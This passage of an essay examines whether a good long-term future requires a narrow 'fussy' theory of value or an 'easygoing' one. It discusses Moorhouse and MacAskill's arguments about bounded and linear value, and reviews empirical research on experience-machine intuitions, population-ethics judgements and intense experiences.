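There is little direct evidence for fat tails. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky described moments before his epileptic fits as worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both of exaggerating. They also cite a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people may be unable to measure their memories on such a scale, and an experience that is twice as intense need not be twice as valuable.

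Someone with a linear view still has to take a large gap seriously even if she is only half convinced that it exists. If the best design is equally likely to be twice or a thousand times as efficient as ordinary human life, it is 501 times as efficient in expectation.

A stronger reason to reject linear views is that they seem fanatical. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be vastly better than a guarantee of the free society. Many people will think that any theory that implies this is mistaken.

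### Value with a ceiling

A theorist can avoid such gambles by holding that value is bounded, meaning that no world's value can exceed some fixed limit. As a world approaches the limit, each further improvement adds less. This view seems easygoing, since a civilisation might get most of the way to the limit with a small share of its resources.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, it makes little practical difference. The universe may be infinite and is probably full of other civilisations, so anything humanity does would change its total value only slightly. Because a small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, value would still rise almost in proportion to resources over the range that humans can affect, and the view would be as fussy as a linear one.

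The limit could apply instead to the difference humanity makes. But then an option can count as better while giving the universe worse prospects. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and any value humanity adds beyond 6 doesn't count. The safe option adds 5 in either case, so the universe ends up worth 5 or 15. The risky option adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4 if it is worth 10, so the universe ends up worth 16 or 6. Those are better prospects than 5 or 15, but the risky option's counted differences are 6 and −4, which average 1. The safe option's average is 5, so it counts as better.

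A theorist who accepts this must still decide how to combine goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. She can apply the limit to each separately and add the results, or subtract the bads from the goods and apply the limit once. For example, let *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which never exceeds 1, and let one unit of good be what the free society achieves around one star. That society scores *f*(1) = 0.5, half the limit. The table shows what happens when a civilisation spreads across all 10^22 stars within reach and some of them contain equally weighty bads.

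| Stars given over to bads | Separately: *f*(goods) + *f*(−bads) | Jointly: *f*(goods − bads) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | Just under 0.5 | 1 |
| Ten | 0.09 | 1 |
| A quarter of them | 0 | 1 |
| Half of them | 0 | 0 |

If we count goods and bads separately, using one part in 10^22 of resources for bads is enough to stop a future from being mostly great. In a world with $400 trillion of wealth, that share would be about four millionths of a cent. An even smaller share would be enough if bads weigh more than goods or have no limit. On such a view, it matters little how people pursue the good, but it matters enormously that they prevent even the slightest harm.

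Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to count goods and bads separately. OscarD objects that it is unclear what to count. A headache during a happy life is a bad if we count moments, but perhaps not if we count whole lives. This choice could greatly change the number of bads in a civilisation across 10^22 stars, which would contain a great many headaches.

Combining goods and bads first produces an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it can also make the verdict on a future depend on a tiny change. On this view, if half the stars contained goods and half contained equally weighty bads, the future would be no better than extinction, but adding one free society around one more star would make it mostly great. That is hard to believe, since both futures contain the same enormous amount of suffering.

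Bounded views also have trouble with terrible futures. If there is a limit on how bad things can get, adding vast suffering to an already dreadful world hardly matters. Without such a limit, a small risk of disaster can make extinction look better than survival. Suppose the worst future is worth −10,000 and the best is worth 1. A 99.9% chance of the best and a 0.1% chance of the worst then has an expected value of about −9, compared with 0 for extinction.

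Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow range of views is easygoing and that those views are implausible. But every view they consider implies something hard to accept. Someone who is certain that the free society is better than a tiny chance of perfection could keep an easygoing view despite its faults, just as linear theorists keep their view despite its fanaticism. The essay does show that anyone with an easygoing view has to explain where the limit lies and how suffering affects it, rather than simply say they are relaxed about the future.

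### Being unsure which view is right

Moorhouse and MacAskill test whether someone who is unsure about these views would get a moderate answer by averaging them. In their test, the person thinks three utilitarian views are equally likely. The first puts no limit on how good or bad things can be, the second limits only the good, and the third limits both.

| Future | No limits | Limit on good only | Limits on both |
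|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free society | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −10,000 | −1 |

The free society averages about 0.53, so it would be mostly great. But this calculation treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three views, and the views don't require that. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that astronomers in the 1920s began to realise the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the discovery would have cut the weight of the view with no limits to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd.

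Another method gives the views equal scores where they seem to agree. The first two views both count suffering in proportion to its amount, so the worst future could score −10,000 on both. The best future then scores 10,000 on the view with no limits. The two views that limit the good agree about good futures, so the best future still scores 1 on each.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of the free society and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia and dystopia have the best and worst feasible values, the plans have the following average values.

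| Method | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Same gap between extinction and the best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Matching the views where they agree | 167 | 1,667 |

With the same confidence in the same three views, a person would judge the ambitious plan a catastrophe by one method and ten times better than the cautious plan by the other. A third method equalises how widely each view's scores vary across possible outcomes. According to the essay, the plans score almost equally under this method, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

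Moorhouse and MacAskill favour the second and third methods. Both give the view with no limits more weight in choices between good futures, so being unsure does not make a person easygoing. They also mention the reply that, if people had to decide how much influence to give that view before knowing what the universe was like, they might reserve most of that influence for worlds where they could create far more value than in ours. The view would then have little influence here. Because the result depends so much on the method, nobody should choose the ambitious plan on the basis of a calculation like this.

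### What the fractions leave out

The gamble measure assumes that, for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. Suppose a woman thinks the strange minds' future is better than a gamble with a 20% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, but worse than the same gamble with a 70% chance. For chances in between, she can't rank the future against the gamble, and more thought doesn't help. The strange minds' future then has no exact value, and she can't say whether it is mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that ruling out such cases is a substantial assumption. If many futures are like this, a slightly different theory might often lead to a future that is different but not worse.

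Fractions can also give the wrong impression of a good world. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* has a diagram that places the present world and the free society close together near zero, far from the best futures. A reader could take this to mean that ending war, poverty and factory farming would achieve almost nothing. Moorhouse himself calls this problem a "missing mood" in the discussion thread. He says it would be wrong to think of a world near zero on this scale as barren or hollow, because its joy, freedom and discoveries would be real and could far exceed all the good people have enjoyed so far.

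This reply is good because the fraction measures how close a world comes to the best one, not how well its people live. If astronomers found another trillion reachable galaxies, the free society's score on a linear view would fall to about a fiftieth of what it was, but nobody's life there would get worse. The reply doesn't change the ranking, though. Someone with a linear view must still prefer a small chance of the best future to a guarantee of this wonderful one, and people can find that incredible without misreading the fraction.

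### A few tastes too many or too few

An unnecessary taste can waste resources or rule out something better. Suppose a civilisation insists that every mind have a human-shaped body, although bodies add nothing of value. On a linear view, if the bodies use a sixth of its resources, the civilisation loses a sixth of the achievable value. But if the rule excludes minds that could produce a thousand times as much value per joule, the civilisation loses 99.9%. On an easygoing view with a low limit on value, neither mistake would matter much, because the civilisation could make up for its inefficiency by using more stars.

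Extra resources can't make up for the absence of something essential. In Yudkowsky's example of machines that make discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, a billion more galaxies of machines would add no value if only conscious beings matter. Other omissions are less serious. A theorist might leave music off her list, but people in the free society would make it anyway. The bliss minds can't add anything their designers forgot, so their future depends much more on the designers being right.

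If people are unsure whether a human taste matters, such as one for friendship or difficult games, they can therefore limit the loss by allowing it without requiring the strange minds to share it. This protects against many small mistakes about what makes a life good, but not against mistakes about scale. A hundred billion contented people may not want to fill the galaxies with anything, and on a linear view that would lose almost all the possible value.

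Moorhouse describes two groups who might disagree about this once obvious catastrophes have been avoided. One wants the future to remain recognisably human in its values. The other, which includes the writer Dan Faggella, who argues for a "worthy successor", thinks a great future must be radically different. On a fussy view, each group may think the other would waste nearly everything, although trade might give both most of what they want. Moorhouse also considers a more relaxed person, who needs only her own part of the universe to go as she likes and the rest to contain nothing morally repugnant. He thinks such positions are harder to defend than they look, but not hopeless.

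A reader of the thread doubts that people should aim for the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to an island that a ship is trying to reach, and the reader would rather improve the ship. If the crew will probably miss the island, they might do better to look for calmer and richer waters nearby. This is sensible advice for people who don't know which of their tastes matter. But they could still lose a lot of value if they settled permanently in the first pleasant place they found, for example by committing every galaxy to the free society.

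A narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers design them to fly. But engineers find out quickly when a design fails, because the aeroplane crashes. A civilisation that had chosen a slightly wrong theory might get no such warning, particularly if it had built its citizens, like the contented minds, to be satisfied with the result.

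## Whether present-day judgements are evidence about transformed lives

People choosing a theory of value can't test it directly, so they imagine the futures it recommends and notice how they react. Yudkowsky rejects the life of a happy blob because he doesn't want to live it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill have to argue against a strong intuition in favour of the free society. Philosophers and psychologists have measured some reactions of this kind, and many change with details that should make no difference.

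### Already inside the machine

The best-known argument against hedonism relies on people's reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people might just dislike leaving the life they know, so he reversed the offer. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's account, a man comes to your door, apologises because your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

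De Brigard gave each version of the story to 24 American students. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, only 13% of those who read one version chose reality, which would be three people. If that was the version in which a maximum-security prison awaited them outside, the low figure would be unsurprising whatever they thought of reality. A neutral version is more informative. When De Brigard added that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, reality became less appealing. He attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) still gives that explanation, along with people's dislike of risk.

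*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) tested a series of versions of the thought experiment on marketing and philosophy students. With Nozick's 1974 wording, 84% chose reality. That figure fell by 16 percentage points when Weijers removed some distractions, and by another 12 when students chose for a stranger. It fell by 12 more when the stranger had already spent half her life in the machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there. In that last version, 55% chose the machine. Only the last step isolates the effect of the status quo, so status quo bias may explain less than a third of the total change, though choosing for a stranger probably weakens that bias too.

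Many people also reject the terms of the thought experiment. Weijers found that 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine rejected its terms, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Löhr in which 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the case wrongly in some way, compared with 39% of laypeople. One philosopher objected that a girlfriend would be sad. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. But the pill changes only how people feel and leaves them in touch with the world, so its popularity could mean that they do care about reality.

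These results badly weaken the argument that reality must be good for people because nearly everyone chooses it. In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) deny that nearly everyone chooses reality once the story's distorting details are removed. They also deny that valuing reality is the best explanation when nearly everyone does choose it. However, the results don't show that hedonism is true. If only the feel of a life mattered, everyone who accepted the story should have picked the machine, yet about 45% of Weijers's students chose reality even in the version most favourable to the machine. Weijers concludes that this version gives no strong evidence either way. Preferring the life one already has also isn't always a bias. A woman who learns that her life is a simulation may reasonably refuse to leave because she loves the people in it.

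Some philosophers compare two lives that feel exactly alike, one real and one in an experience machine, instead of asking whether people would plug in. When Rowland tested this comparison, more than 90% of people said a stranger should choose the real life, but Rowland didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. Someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should still pick the real life, because she loses no pleasure by doing so and there is a 1% chance that reality matters.

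In a study at a Chinese university, Inglis asked about a world closer to that of the bliss minds, where every sentient being receives constant pure pleasure with no virtual reality. Only 5.3% of participants called it a good future that we should want to achieve. They may have pictured drug addicts or found the idea boring, though the bliss minds never would. De Brigard's reversal can't correct for this, because a mind that knows only pleasure couldn't understand the offer to leave.

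### Predicting one's own tastes

To imagine living a very different life, a person has to imagine wanting different things. People may be bad at this even over ten years. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *The end of history illusion* (2013), measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked participants how much they had changed in the past decade, how much they would change in the next, or both. At every age, participants reported large changes over the previous decade and predicted much smaller ones for the next. They would also overpay for future chances to enjoy what they currently liked.

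Suppose thirty-year-olds expect to change little by forty, while forty-year-olds remember changing a great deal since thirty. One group is probably wrong, but it might be the older one, who may misremember what they were like at thirty. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the study reporting this illusion relies on people's memories of themselves and would be more convincing with data on actual change.

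The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised another problem, which Berreby explains on the website Big Think. People can expect some change without expecting any particular one. If a man has a 30% chance of changing his taste in each of five things, such as food and music, over the next decade, his best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so he predicts no changes. But the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, if they are independent, and on average he will later remember one and a half changes. He appears to have the illusion even though he has made no mistake. Berreby says only the study of personality compared past and future change on the same terms.

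Even if the illusion is real, it shows only that people expect to keep their present tastes longer than they will, not that their later tastes are better. A student who will care less about injustice at fifty has no reason to care less about it now. The finding is still a good reason not to build a permanent future around what people currently enjoy, particularly as these volunteers couldn't edit their minds and were looking only ten years ahead.

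### Counting happy and unhappy lives

People can judge whole populations without predicting their own tastes, but these judgements are inconsistent in other ways. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (*Population ethical intuitions*, 2022) ran nine online experiments with a combined final sample of 4,191 Americans.

In the first experiment, 474 people judged a world of extreme happiness, like falling in love, and extreme unhappiness, like torture. Those who considered a population of both happy and unhappy people said on average that about 76% would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. Torture may be more intense than love, so 278 people in another experiment were told that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%.

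In two further experiments, with 157 and 369 people, participants rated adding an extremely happy person to a world as good and adding an extremely unhappy one as equally bad. These ratings go against the view, popular among philosophers, that creating a happy person is morally neutral. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a different study by Caviola's group, on when people would press a button to create a new world.

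| What people judged | Happy people needed to balance one unhappy person |
|---|---|
| An existing world with extreme happiness and suffering | About 3 |
| An existing world with mild, equally intense happiness and suffering | About 1.6 |
| Adding one extremely happy or unhappy person | About 1, going by the strength of the ratings |
| Pressing a button to create a new world | About 100 |

The questions differ, so people can answer them differently. Someone might reasonably need stronger grounds to create a world than to be glad that one exists. But a theorist deciding how heavily to weigh suffering could find support here for almost any figure from 1 to 100.

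Judgements about large populations raise more problems. When 213 people compared a thousand people at the greatest possible happiness, +100, with larger but less happy populations, they preferred 100,000 people at +90 and were roughly indifferent between the thousand and 100,000 at +70. But they preferred the thousand to a billion people at +50, who would have 500,000 times as much happiness in total. In another experiment, 789 people compared populations that differed only in size. Those who considered happy populations preferred one billion people to ten billion, and their median ideal was 1.5 million, far below the free society's hundred billion. Some mentioned crowding, although the researchers had told them that the civilisation would have several planets and no overpopulation.

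Caviola and colleagues described a world of a thousand people suffering as badly as possible, at −100. Participants tended to prefer a world with the same thousand people and another thousand at −90, which has far more suffering but a better average. Asked in the abstract, they said it was bad for new unhappy people to exist even if those people were less unhappy than average. About 35% of those asked about unhappy populations contradicted themselves in this way. Instructions to think carefully moved answers somewhat towards judging by total welfare, though for unhappy populations in this experiment the shift was too small to be statistically reliable.

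Some of the confusion comes from mistakes in arithmetic. In an experiment with 825 people, only 47% recognised that 4,000 people at +60 have the same total happiness as 6,000 at +40. But those who got the sums right also preferred the higher average, so better arithmetic wouldn't have removed the preference. Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the research for The Unjournal, a reviewing organisation, calls it a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think.

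### Judging the most intense experiences

Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey of intense experiences as evidence that value is fat-tailed. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, who ran the survey, suggest in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) that the strongest pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. They recruited people in 2019 through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and kept 97 responses after removing 13 that probably came from bots. Respondents recalled their most intense pleasures and pains, rated each from 0 to 10, and said how many times as intense the strongest was as the second strongest. The median answer was two for both pleasure and pain.

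If each step down the scale also halved the intensity, seven steps would cover a range of more than a hundred to one. But a large gap between someone's two strongest memories doesn't show that the other gaps are as large. Simulated experiences fitted the survey answers better when extremes, though rare, were frequent enough to matter, but the simulations compared only two shapes of distribution, and the survey was a small pilot.

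The survey also found that people's direct comparisons of pleasures didn't match their ratings. Ratings of 10 and 8 imply that one pleasure was 1.25 times as intense as the other. When asked directly, over 85% of people gave a larger ratio than their ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think the ordinary scale compresses a wide range of experience into its top end, so a 10 may be much better than a 9. If they are right, someone who imagines the bliss minds by thinking of her best day and adding a little may be imagining far too little pleasure. Another possibility is that people use "twice as intense" as a figure of speech.

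### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't properly value some experiences until they have had them. People usually choose by asking how good each outcome would be for them and how likely it is. But a woman who has seen only black and white can't work out what seeing red would be like, so she can't say how much she would value it for its own sake. Other experiences change what a person cares about, and some do both. Having a first child, for example, may give a woman feelings she couldn't have imagined and make her want things she didn't want before. She can't rely on her present preferences, since she may lose them, or on her future ones, since she doesn't yet know what they will be.

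Paul also imagines an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say they love it but that no human could understand why. Their reports are hard to use as evidence, because becoming a vampire might make anyone approve of being one. Paul thinks a person can still choose rationally if she chooses in order to discover what the new life is like, without claiming to know she will enjoy it.

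Someone deciding whether to have a child can ask parents, whose brains are much like hers, what it is like. Nobody has yet become a radically different kind of mind, and the first person to do so might no longer share the standards of those waiting for her report. Small steps would help, because someone who had made one slight change could describe it to people who were still nearly like her. Those people would learn much less about where a thousand such changes might lead. Curiosity is a better reason for one volunteer to try a reversible change than for a civilisation to commit every galaxy to it.

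Paul's argument is mainly about the value of what a life is like from the inside. Hurka could work out how many varied goals a strange mind had achieved without knowing how the work felt, and a preference theorist could check whether the mind got what it wanted. People also know something about experiences they have never had, and have good reason to avoid torture without having undergone it. A hedonist deciding how many galaxies to fill with a new kind of bliss has a harder problem, because the value of the bliss depends entirely on how good it feels.

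### Why theories still need these judgements

A theory of value has no support if it cannot be tested against any judgement, so people should not simply ignore their reactions to strange futures and follow a theory. Hedonists begin with the judgement that agony is bad, and Hurka begins with admiration for people who do difficult things well. Without such judgements, the theory that paperclips are valuable would have as much support as either of theirs. Logic could not rule it out, because it does not contradict itself.

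The main theories of value largely agree about familiar cases, so a sceptic who tested them only on those cases would have little basis for choosing which to trust on the rest. The theories disagree about unusual cases, which people judge least reliably.

Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and our intuitions is a problem for the theory or for the intuitions. The experiments suggest deciding this case by case. A judgement loses credibility if it changes with the wording of a question or with which life a person starts in. But experiments can't discredit every judgement at once, because interpreting them requires judging which differences are irrelevant. For instance, a total utilitarian thinks average welfare is irrelevant when judging whether to add miserable people to a miserable world, and she needs a reason for thinking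 so.

The most robust judgements seem to be that happiness is good for whoever feels it and that suffering is bad. In Caviola and colleagues' experiments, people thought it good to add a happy person and bad to add an unhappy one, whether the world was empty or already held ten billion people. Participants who chose to add suffering to raise average happiness tended to reject that principle when they considered it directly. Judgements about the exact weight of suffering and the ideal size of a population are much less secure.

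The strong preference for the free society over a small chance of the best feasible future is an intermediate case. It may partly reflect a reasonable dislike of risking extinction. But status quo bias could also contribute, because the free society is the future most like the present, and so could a failure of imagination, because the best feasible future may contain experiences that nobody can picture.

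### Telling a taste from a value

Surveys can show that most people want to keep boredom, for example, but not whether they value the search for new things or are merely used to it. An experiment could help if people could edit their minds safely. Volunteers could remove their desire for novelty for a year and then restore it, and minds that had never had the desire could try it for a year. Researchers would ask everyone which condition they preferred, both while they had the desire and while they lacked it.

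| Answer with the desire | Answer without it | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Better to have it | Better to be without it | A taste, or attachment to one's current condition |
| Better to have it | Better to have it | Something worth keeping, perhaps a value |
| Better to be without it | Better to be without it | A burden that people should be free to remove |

The researchers would have to record each answer at the time, since Jarrett's worry about memory applies here too. They would also need to check that the edit changed only the desire and not the volunteers' willingness to approve of whatever state they were in. The contented minds would endorse their condition in any such trial because their makers designed them to. Agreement between minds with different designers would be better evidence, but not proof, because they might all overlook the same thing.

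Researchers could already ask the simpler question of whether people want a thing only for themselves or also for minds quite unlike their own. A woman who likes difficult puzzles may not care whether a distant alien likes them too. If she would be sorry to learn that the alien never discovered anything, she probably values discovery and doesn't just enjoy it. That wouldn't make her right, since people have often wanted strangers to share their customs. She would also need to explain what the alien was missing without just describing how she would feel in its place.
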